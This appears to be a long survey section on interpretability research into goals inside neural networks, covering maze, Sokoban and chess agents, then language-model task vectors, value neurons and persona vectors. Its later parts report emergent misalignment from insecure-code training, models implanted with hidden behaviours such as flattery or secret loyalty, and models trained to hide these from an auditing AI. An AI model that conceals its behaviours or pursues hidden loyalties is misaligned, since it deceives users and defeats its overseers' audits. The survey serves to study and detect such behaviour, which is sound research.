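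The edit retargets the agent only partially. Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either version of the edit, so the network probably has other ways of finding cheese that the edit does not affect. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were also harder to reach. When the researchers copied in activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right corner, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

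### Moving the food or changing the appetite

The owner of the map agent can make it go right from B either by setting the food's reward to 0 or by swapping the food and the water on the agent's map. The agent takes the same path in both cases, but the second edit leaves the reward table unchanged and only makes the map wrong about where the food is.

Writing a false cheese location into one of the network's channels changes where the network represents the cheese. The agent then acts as it normally would if the cheese were there, which sometimes means ignoring it.

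Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports this reading. They took the network's activations in a maze with cheese, subtracted its activations in the same maze without cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent seek cheese less often, but adding it changed nothing. If the vector represented how much the agent likes cheese, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more often. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Subtracting it often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the image.

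A second vector is harder to interpret. The researchers altered mazes so that the agent could get further up in the top right corner, and again took the difference in activations. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, and they suspect that it raises the priority of going there. However, they obtained the vector by changing the maze, so it may instead represent a path that leads further up. Subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, which is also evidence against the priority interpretation.

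An edit that made the agent seek something else, such as dead ends, would be better evidence of a variable that represents its goal. The edit would have to work wherever the dead ends were.

### A plan without a built-in planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Most of this research uses a version with four boxes per level, in which the agent loses 0.1 for every step, gains 1 for putting a box on a target, loses 1 for removing it, and gains 10 for finishing the level.

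In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a model-free network that plays the game well. It has three layers, runs through them three times before each move, and carries activations from one move to the next. It solves more levels when it processes the first image several times before acting, which Guez and colleagues took as a sign of planning.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) trained a network of the same design and found that it gains extra time by walking in circles. Early in a level, the agent often returns to where it started without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. When the researchers made it wait six steps before moving, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. They also trained versions that lost less reward for standing still than for moving, and these stood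 still more often instead of circling.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan itself. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which direction a box would next leave it in and which direction the agent would next enter it from. Each probe used only one layer's 32 activations for that square, but did far better than a similar probe that used the board directly. When the predictions are drawn on the board, they often form connected routes from boxes to targets, and they become more accurate when the network has more time.

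To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They changed its activations so that the probe would output "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route in 90.1 to 98.8 per cent of levels. In other levels, the same method made it push a box along the long route in 56.2 to 80.6 per cent of cases. Random changes of similar size to the activations succeeded in at most 34 per cent of cases on average.

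Bush and colleagues counted an intervention as a success only if the agent also solved the level, with the boxes on the targets. Successful interventions therefore changed the agent's plan but not its goal.

The goal also persists when the plan is edited. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced a worse plan on their network and then stopped intervening, it usually formed a better one and followed it. They also trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next. Using this probe to select a different target changed the agent's actions as intended in at most 13.2 per cent of cases, while interventions with the probe for box directions succeeded in up to 82.5 per cent.

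### How the plan grows

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan more simply and without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each a grid that matches the board. In a path channel for "right", a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will go right. Other path channels do the same for the agent's steps or combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

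The researchers classified 59 channels as path channels. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and erasing 37 random path channels lowered it by 41.3 per cent. They also edited channels to make the agent take a different action:

| What the researchers edited | Edits that changed the action as intended |
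|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, across the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Path channels for the agent | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for the agent | 20.7% |

The score for the agent's path channels is low partly because they affect its actions only when it isn't pushing a box.

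The plan grows from both ends. Imagine a row of six squares with a box on the first and a target on the sixth. To reach the target, the box has to go right from each of the first five squares. In simplified numbers, the path channel for "right" develops like this:

| Stage | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After one extension | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
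| After two extensions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Filters that detect boxes and targets in the image provide the first activations. The network then applies small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. One kernel extends a path segment from the box by copying activation to the next square on the right, and another extends a segment from the target by copying activation to the left. The two segments meet after two extensions, whereas a path that grew only from the box would need four.

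Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, so a path can turn. Walls produce negative activations, and the kernels that extend a path also spread these back along it. A path that runs into a wall therefore fades, starting at its end, and a different one can take its place. In one level, Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activations near a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped paths from fading in this way in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for later moves and 48.9 per cent in the channels for the next few moves.

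If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress one another on the square where the routes split, and only the channel with the stronger activation stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both plans stayed active.

The researchers trained four other networks with the same design, and these developed similar channels and kernels. The account does not explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and 21 of the 96 channels have no clear interpretation.

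### Preferences in the rules of movement

A kernel that copies activation to the right contains knowledge of the world, namely that pushing a box to the right moves it one square in that direction. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these kernels as part of a learned transition model, which nobody designed the network to have.

The network encodes its goals in more than one place. Eight channels mainly mark the positions of targets, and some of these also mark boxes or the agent. The filters that start paths next to targets turn the target positions into goals. So far, the network resembles the map agent in having a map that works for any arrangement of boxes and a separate record of which squares are worth reaching.

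The network favors short routes because its kernels extend paths one square at a time, so a short route usually connects first and then suppresses competing routes. The strength of a path's activation does not represent its length, whereas a Q-function would give a longer route a lower value because each step carries a penalty of 0.1.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares. They drew both routes into the network's starting activations, leaving two squares out of each. The network completed both routes at the same time and chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger on arrival because the route ended in a straight line. When they left three squares out of the longer route and two out of the shorter one, the network chose the shorter one.

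Suppose the agent's owner now wants it to take long routes, perhaps because each step brings a reward of 0.1 instead of a penalty of 0.1. In the map agent, she changes the reward for a step and recomputes. The Sokoban network has no such number to change. She could slow the kernels down, but that would delay every route. Any larger change to them would also affect what the network represents about how boxes move, because the same weights encode both that knowledge and the preference about route length.

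The kernels also contain preferences that nobody rewarded. The kernels for straight lines are stronger than those for turns, so the network tends to plan a turn only when it can't continue straight. In at least one level with two equally good routes, a slight imbalance in the weights made it favour "down" over "right".

Changing the network's skill while keeping its aim has worked better. The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and on larger boards its activations fade before a long path is complete. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the paths by 1.2 let it solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25, compared with 15 by 15 before. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of a level it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. For boards of this size, the researchers had to replace the network's output layer with a probe. The agent still pushed boxes onto targets, but over longer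 distances. A larger factor sometimes made the activations chaotic.

### Does the Sokoban network compare plans?

In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso (2023) hypothesized that a trained game-playing network contains candidate plans and evaluations of how well each serves its objective. If so, a probe might be able to read the evaluations, but Taufeeque et al. (2024) could not find any. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

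In the later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reach a more positive conclusion. Path activations work somewhat like Q-values, because targets raise them, walls lower them, and the strongest one determines the plan. The researchers therefore present the network as a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment.

Whether the network qualifies depends on how strictly one reads the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The network develops competing plans and selects the one that connects early and arrives with a strong activation, but these properties only roughly track the reward the plan will earn. Its standard for ranking plans is spread over the filters that detect targets and the kernels that extend paths. This is much closer to search than the value agent's table is, but the network has no separate objective that someone could remove and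 replace.

### A maze solver for any two points

A simpler network provides an example of a replaceable goal. Given a picture of a maze with two marked squares, it draws the path between them. It learned from correct solutions to 9-by-9 mazes, not from rewards, and also solves a 33-by-33 maze.

The maze-solving network's activations suggest that it fills in dead ends. It marks the two chosen squares as positive and the dead ends as negative, then spreads both marks along the corridors. A mark passes through a junction only after marks have arrived from all but one side. It is positive if any of the arriving marks is positive, and negative otherwise. These mazes have no loops, so the squares that remain positive at the end form the only path between the two chosen squares.

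Marking different squares is enough to give this network a new goal. The method treats every pair alike, so it stores no shortcuts for a particular destination. In this respect it is more flexible than the value agent with the hungry and thirsty settings.

But the network can only connect two points. It can't represent a preference for paths that avoid certain squares, and it never has to choose between paths. Its weights make it connect whichever two points are marked in the picture. Similarly, drawing a target on a different square in Sokoban would send a box there, but making the Sokoban network keep boxes off the targets would require changing how it responds to targets.

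### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero (Leela) combines a network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removes the search and studies how the network alone chooses a move. This network has 109 million parameters, compared with 3.5 million for the maze network and about 1.3 million for the Sokoban network. It is also not model-free in the same sense, because it learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of Leela, which had explored the consequences of moves.

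Leela's network is a transformer, the type most language models use, and it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solves but a weaker network does not. Each puzzle has only one winning first move, followed by the opponent's reply and the player's second move.

They changed each board slightly so that Leela chose a different move, ran the network on the changed board, and copied the activations of a single square into a run on the original. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important. In one layer, replacing its activations reduced the odds of the winning first move by an average amount that would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the first move's landing square and the changed square, the most important other square had a much smaller effect,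 equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from the landing square of the second move back to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind in the network, reduced the odds of the winning move by at least as much as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe on the trained network predicted the second move's landing square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

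These results come from difficult puzzles with a single best line, so they do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions or whether it compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied whether Leela compares lines, using 609 positions with two roughly equal options. Disturbing the square of a later move in one line often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other, as one would expect if it compares the lines by their later moves. Cruz also found effects from the player's third move and weak effects from the fourth.

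The mechanism varies with the position. The component that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most in positions that lead to checkmate, and another is more active when no checkmate is near. Cruz cannot rule out that the network uses sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning. A mechanism specialized in checkmates would also do little to help an engineer who wanted Leela to collect pawns. Xu made a similar argument about Stockfish's shortcuts.

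### Solutions that the network drops

Look-ahead does not always determine Leela's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the network's output layer to the activations of earlier layers to find the move it would choose if it stopped at each one. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some earlier layer produced the winning move but the complete network chose another.

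Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar but somewhat weaker results on these puzzles, so look-ahead was apparently still working. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3 per cent. In 97.0 per cent of cases, however, its value head rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network chose. This comparison slightly favours the value head, because it evaluated positions one move further on.

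Sandmann and colleagues then measured which chess concepts, such as threats and king safety, each layer favours. The later layers increasingly favour safety. When they changed activations to counteract this, the network found the winning move in 71.7 per cent of the puzzles whose solutions it had dropped. A learned bias towards safe play had evidently suppressed many of the solutions.

Training did not reward this habit of favoring safe moves as a second aim. Sandmann and colleagues report that the search results Leela learned to imitate would have given almost all their weight to the winning move. Safe moves are presumably right in most positions, and the network applies the habit even where it is wrong.

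The habit is also hard to remove without losing skill. In 63.4 per cent of the dropped puzzles, the solution survived until the last part of the final layer. That layer also raises the network's playing strength from 1,670 to 2,268 on Elo, the standard chess rating scale, so cutting it out to remove the habit would also remove much of the skill.

If an engineer found Leela's look-ahead and redirected it towards losing, the later layers would still favour moves that are usually safe for a player who wants to win. They might override the losing move just as they override sacrifices. The engineer would then have the same problem as the owner of the map agent that had stopped considering steps to the right.

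### How close the three networks come

On the three tests for a retargetable network, they compare as follows:

| Test | Maze network | Sokoban network | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact goal variable | 11 channels mark the cheese, but other mechanisms also find it | A few channels mark targets, while preferences among routes are in the kernels | None identified |
| Competence after an edit | Reaches new places, mostly near its usual route | Takes new routes to the same targets | Finds solutions it had dropped, for the same goal |
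| Leftover pull | Often goes to the corner anyway | Usually returns to a better plan when the edit stops | Safe play can override look-ahead |

None of these experiments gives a network a new kind of goal. The maze edits come closest, but they only change the cheese's apparent position. The experiments also don't compare an edited network with one trained for the new goal from the start.

Still, they bear on the dispute between Wentworth and Shah. The Sokoban network gives Wentworth some support, because training without a world model produced a planning process that works for many arrangements of boxes and targets, even on much larger boards. Leela looks more like what Shah expects, with look-ahead as one influence alongside many habits suited to winning at chess. The Sokoban network's preference for short routes also supports Shah, since even this orderly planner has part of its aim in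 its rules of movement.

### What a board makes easy

All these networks have goals that people can see, or at least moves that they can point to. Cheese and targets occupy particular squares, and the networks keep separate activations for each square, so Mini and colleagues could recognize a channel that tracks the cheese by looking at it. Nobody could find a goal such as honesty by comparing activations with a picture of the board, because it has no location there. Finding the cheese channel is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would find such a goal.

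The link between a goal and a place also makes it hard to separate a network's objective from its perception. If an edit makes the agent walk to an empty square, it may have changed either the objective or what the agent perceives there. Tasks in which the agent has to choose between several kinds of object would distinguish the two better.

The Sokoban network's design may also encourage planning. It processes every position repeatedly and applies the same kernels at every square, which suits a method that extends paths step by step. Taufeeque and colleagues found a plan that influences behaviour in a network without this repeated processing, but the detailed account of kernels and channels covers only the original design. A transformer might solve the same puzzles differently.

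Each network was trained on only one task. The maze network was always rewarded for reaching the cheese, and the Sokoban network for putting boxes on targets, so training did not favor storing the goal as a separate variable that could be changed. Failing to find such a variable in these networks is therefore only weak evidence that it is also missing from networks that have to pursue many different goals.

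## Goals and knowledge inside language models

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its task can change with every prompt, from translating a sentence to finding a name in a story. Its training therefore favours representing the current task separately from what the model knows, unlike the training of the maze, Sokoban and chess networks. But developers also train in dispositions that no prompt mentions, such as honesty, and these are stored in the weights. A prompted goal is instead an input, like the hungry or thirsty setting of the value agent's switch, so an engineer may be able to replace one but not the other.

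### Moving a task to another prompt

Given the prompt "Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago, Egypt:", a language model will usually continue with "Cairo", although the prompt contains no instruction to name capitals. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the activations that encode such a task. They focused on attention heads, the transformer components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

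They first recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. Then they shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer revealed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its recorded average. If this made the right answer more likely, the head probably carried information about the task. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the 10 most influential of 448 heads. The function vector of a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

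v = a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀

The researchers added this vector to the activations about a third of the way through the network, at the last token of a prompt that contained a single word and no examples. Across six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and French translation, accuracy rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. These figures cover only words that the model handled correctly when it had ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing skill the vector can activate.

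The antonym vector does more than make certain answers likely. Todd and colleagues built a substitute vector that favoured the same 100 words, but its accuracy was only 4.8 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent for the original. The original seems to start a procedure that later layers carry out. It also works in ordinary sentences. After the words "The word 'x' means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x in 1.5 per cent of cases without the vector and 55.2 per cent with it.

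A function vector is therefore a compact variable that changes the task without changing the model's knowledge of capitals or French. However, it seems to work only for tasks that the model can already do. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested vectors for 12 tasks in six models. They worked best on tasks that a model already did fairly well without examples, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. A vector for naming a word's category succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time in one model and 8.5 per cent in another.

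Todd and colleagues also tried to specify a task by arithmetic, without demonstrating it. For example, they calculated a vector for "name the capital of the last country in the list" as

copy the last item + capital of the first item − copy the first item

In GPT-J, this vector was 60 per cent accurate, compared with 32 per cent for ten examples of the task. But the same arithmetic for translating the last word into French was only 6 per cent accurate, compared with 45 per cent for examples. Apparently only some tasks combine in this way, so an engineer could not rely on the method to set a new goal.

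If a language model stored its current task in a single place, an instruction and a set of examples should both set the task there. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" and compared the attention heads involved with those used for examples. Of the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt, only 4 were the same in Llama models with 8 billion parameters, and 7 in models with 3 billion. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, though in some models adding the same vector twice helped about as much. An engineer who overwrote the task in one set of heads might therefore leave it intact in the other.

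Whether the method works also depends on the model and the position in the prompt. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective function vectors tend to activate only at the colon before an answer, and that they failed to induce tasks in Gemma 3 when the prompt contained no examples. Nadaf's experiments succeeded with the older Gemma 2, but used a simpler vector, the difference between average activations with and without examples.

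### A new question about an old story

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, moved a question from one prompt to another that contained a whole text. Suppose the first prompt tells a story set in Valencia and asks for the city. The second tells a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the main character's name. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt, saved its activations at the last token in one layer, and copied them into the same place while the model processed the second prompt. The result in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, depended on the layer:

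| Layer of the copied activations | The model answers | Answer in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | The second question about the second story | Bob |
| 15 to 16 | The first question about the second story | Paris |
| After 27 | The first question about the first story | Valencia |

Copying in the early layers changes nothing because the question has not yet reached the last token. Copying in the late layers transfers the answer, which is already there. In the middle layers, the last token holds the question but not the answer, so the later layers look up the answer in whichever story the prompt contains. The researchers call this effect request patching.

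They tested it on 18 models, with tasks that included translation, reading code and tracking the values of variables. They used only the 106 combinations of model and task in which the model was right more than 70 per cent of the time. In 98 of them, the model assigned the right answer to the copied question at least 70 per cent of its usual probability. Copying even worked between prompts that put the question before the story and prompts that put it after, so the activations seem to represent the question's meaning rather than the prompt's layout.

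Request patching failed in large models on a task of continuing an abstract pattern of letters. Variengien and Winsor suspect that this task is too simple for a large model to need separate stages. Pythia-2.8b as a whole separates the question from the lookup, but it has no single component that does the lookup for every story. The heads that fetch the answer vary with the content of the story, and one of them contributes much only if the city is Cusco.

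The researchers also used the method to correct a model's task. Text they inserted into stories made Pythia-12b name a false city, which lowered its accuracy to 15.5 per cent. Copying in the question from a single clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5 per cent, so the model had evidently kept its ability to find the right city.

For questions of this kind, interventions separate the aim from the knowledge more cleanly than in any of the game-playing networks. But the answer to almost every question is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to plan. The copy also leaves the model disposed to answer whatever question it is given, like the employee who accepts a new assignment.

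### A decoded map of a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on walking to a square in grids of up to 15 by 15, a task that requires planning. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, and the model could reason in writing before it chose a move.

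The researchers trained probes to identify what each grid square contains, using a few of the activations the model produced before it started to reason. A probe with a hidden layer was right for about 70 per cent of squares, and for 75.7 per cent in grids of 11 by 11. A linear probe was right for only 39.1 per cent on those grids. The decoded map was blurred, with several neighbouring squares labelled as the goal, but the most likely positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones. Walls were harder to recover than the agent or the goal.

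Another decoder predicted the next ten moves at once. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded after the model had reasoned and 41.5 per cent from activations recorded before, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It predicted the first five moves correctly in at most 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. The activations therefore contain some information about later moves, but the decoder could not extract a complete plan from them.

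Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent were, compared with about 87 per cent on the real grid, so the decoded map explained the model's behaviour slightly less well than the real grid did. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were optimal on the decoded map, which the researchers interpret as sensible action on inaccurate beliefs. Chance may account for part of this figure. In an open grid with the goal diagonally ahead, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a random move would fit the map half the time. The share was indeed highest in grids with few walls, at 88.4 per cent, and lowest in mazes, at 37.4 per cent.

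The probe learned to locate a marked square from the model's activations, but a model can represent where that square is without having the goal of reaching it. If the model were instructed to stay as far from the square as possible, it would still need to represent the square's position, and the same probe might still locate it. To find the goal, researchers would have to keep the grid fixed, change the instruction from "reach" to "avoid", and look for activations that change with the instruction and control the moves.

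The model may not use the decoded map to choose its moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from prompts in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked did not affect the model's actions. Changing all layers did, but only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. A successful edit of this kind would change the model's belief about where the square is, as the false cheese did in the maze network.

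Something besides the prompted goal also influenced the agent. When the grid contained a key but no door, the key was useless, yet the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its suboptimal moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training texts that keys matter in games. If so, the tendency to pursue keys was in the model's weights, where it competed with the prompted goal, and changing the prompt would not remove it.

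### Neurons that predict success

A prediction of success might seem closer to a goal than a map is. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for such predictions in models that solve problems step by step. They defined the reward as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of an unfinished solution is the probability that the model will answer correctly.

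They trained a probe to predict this value from all the activations in one layer. Training pushed the prediction at each token towards the prediction at the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual result. The researchers then removed the probe's inputs with the smallest weights. It predicted success about equally well with less than 1 per cent of them, and they named the remaining ones value neurons. (A neuron here is one number in the layer's activations.)

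The researchers call some of the model's neurons dopamine neurons, after brain cells that respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. To find them, they divided solutions into paragraphs, let the model finish the problem several times from the end of each paragraph, and counted how often it succeeded. They trained a second probe to predict the change in this success rate from one paragraph to the next, and again a small share of the probe's inputs was enough. The activation of one such neuron peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical error.

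These predictions are useful but modest. After the model had read each problem but before it began to answer, its value neurons had about a 67 per cent chance of ranking a problem it would solve above one it would fail, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone achieved 62 per cent, and guessing would achieve 50. Using the dopamine probe to choose the best of four candidates for each paragraph raised average accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, to 72.3 per cent, compared with 66.1 per cent for choosing at random.

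The ablation results are more dramatic. Xu and colleagues set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.2 to 20.3 per cent, while zeroing random neurons left it at 74.6 per cent. They also compared reasoning with factual recall, using only layer 2:

| Benchmark | Ability tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
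|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Factual recall | 27.2% | 24.2% |

This result is consistent with an agent losing its motivation and keeping its knowledge, but it could have other explanations. Of the four layers tested on MATH500, layer 2 showed the least damage from ablation, so recall might suffer more in the others. Errors also have many chances to spread in a long solution, while a factual answer takes only a few words. Xu and colleagues describe the causal evidence as preliminary, partly because some value neurons may simply have large activations that many computations depend on.

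A model can also predict success without wanting it, just as a bookmaker can estimate a horse's chances without caring which horse wins. As with the value heads of game-playing agents, such a prediction need not control the network's choices. If value neurons contained a desire to be right, removing them should harm factual answers too, because those can also be right or wrong. The results fit better with the neurons helping the model keep track of a solution. An edit that made the model skilfully pursue something else, such as a convincing wrong answer, would be better evidence of an aim.

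### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Trained dispositions are harder to locate, because no word in the prompt specifies them. One method is the persona vector, from work by Chen and colleagues (2025). As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, it starts with a description of a trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

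v = average with the trait − average without the trait

Adding a positive multiple of v to the activations strengthens the trait, and adding a negative multiple suppresses it. Researchers can also monitor how strongly the vector is present. It is built similarly to Nadaf's function vectors, but the trait is meant to persist across tasks, which it does imperfectly. According to *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), such vectors express some traits poorly, and the model's text becomes less coherent as researchers combine more of them.

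Further training can change many traits at once. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash. The rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. When the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course, the broad effect largely disappeared. The apparent purpose of the code therefore affected what the model learned.

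A model may give bad answers because it is misaligned or because it has become less able. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark to distinguish these causes. It compares each model with its earlier version and, for 12 of 13 training sets, with a twin trained on the same prompts but with good answers. It also measures ability, coherence and refusals separately. The twins showed almost no misalignment, so the topics of the prompts were not the cause. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in how they misbehaved, for instance in how much they deceived or discriminated. One number, or one direction in activation space, is therefore unlikely to describe every case.

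In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) nevertheless found a large common part across topics in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any harmful training. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as careful, so the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four topics, these differences were summarized by four directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The topics' sets of directions overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random sets would overlap by 0.0008.

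Adding the shared directions to the original model caused misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of its answers, while adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. Other researchers had trained three models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, and these models had also shifted in nearly the same direction. The original model apparently already represented a reckless speaker, and training made it act like one. However, removing these directions while a misaligned model was answering eliminated only 36 per cent of the misalignment, so they account for only part of the change.

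Some results also differed from those of Betley and colleagues. After Nadaf trained the Qwen model on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent when the code was framed as educational. The stated purpose of the code did not have the expected effect on this smaller model's behaviour.

Harmful training doesn't seem to destroy a model's representation of good conduct either. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Adding an honesty vector extracted before this training lowered the rate and raised the model's score on an honesty test above that of the original model. The average quality of its conduct only partly recovered.

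### Removing the disposition and keeping the knowledge

Nadaf also tried to remove the disposition while leaving the rest of the model intact. The most effective intervention deleted the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout the harmful training. It reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero and made the model's answers more coherent. Deleting random directions instead left the misaligned share at 27.5 per cent.

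But the model no longer gave the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its adherence to this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a failure if the aim was to teach the narrow behaviour without the broad one. It is weaker evidence that the model lost knowledge, since a model can stop giving bad advice without forgetting what it knows. Adherence and misalignment are also not independent measures. Both are determined by the same score for good conduct, so anything that improves conduct everywhere lowers both.

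A fairer test of knowledge is whether the model can still portray a reckless adviser when asked, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented the harmful training from changing the weights along a set of directions that misaligned models share. The share of misaligned answers hardly changed, from 22.6 to 20.9 per cent. Nadaf also asked the model to play a capable bad author and measured the difference in log-probability between in-character and ordinary answers. This difference fell from 9.31 to 3.50, whereas blocking random directions left it at 9.56. The intervention therefore removed much of the model's ability to depict bad conduct but little of the conduct itself.

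Editing the weights after training also failed. In one attempt, Nadaf tried to delete the disposition while keeping the ability to portray a bad author, but the ability declined at least as much as the disposition. This result is too uncertain to show that the two are inseparable. In another attempt, Nadaf removed the reckless-speaker directions from the weights, then added them back to the activations, and misalignment returned at the same dose as in the unedited model. All these attempts used a single model and edited its weights along similar directions, which may have been the wrong ones. They show that an edit that seems to remove a disposition may only hide it, so testing an edited model without trying to bring the disposition back can be misleading.

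The close connection between goals and knowledge may be limited to knowledge about people and their conduct. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes evidence that the places where a model stores facts remain largely stable when developers turn it into an assistant, while the directions that control refusal change substantially. It proposes different training objectives for removing dangerous knowledge and for removing toxic language. If the evidence is right, an engineer could change whether a model refuses a question about viruses without changing what it knows about biology. Removing deceitfulness would be harder if the model deceives using the same representations it uses to recognize or describe a liar.

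### When a description becomes conduct

A language model can also acquire a disposition by learning facts about how a model behaves. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 showed it. The documents contained no demonstrations to imitate, but models trained on them behaved as described when a prompt told them they were PRISM-4. The idea for this method came from Marks and colleagues' (2025) audit of a model with a hidden objective.

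Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to admit their behaviours and had another AI system investigate them. Using ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts. It did best, at 58.0 per cent, with a tool that had the model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format. A model may conceal as an assistant what it still reproduces elsewhere, so the training had changed the assistant's answers more than the underlying knowledge.

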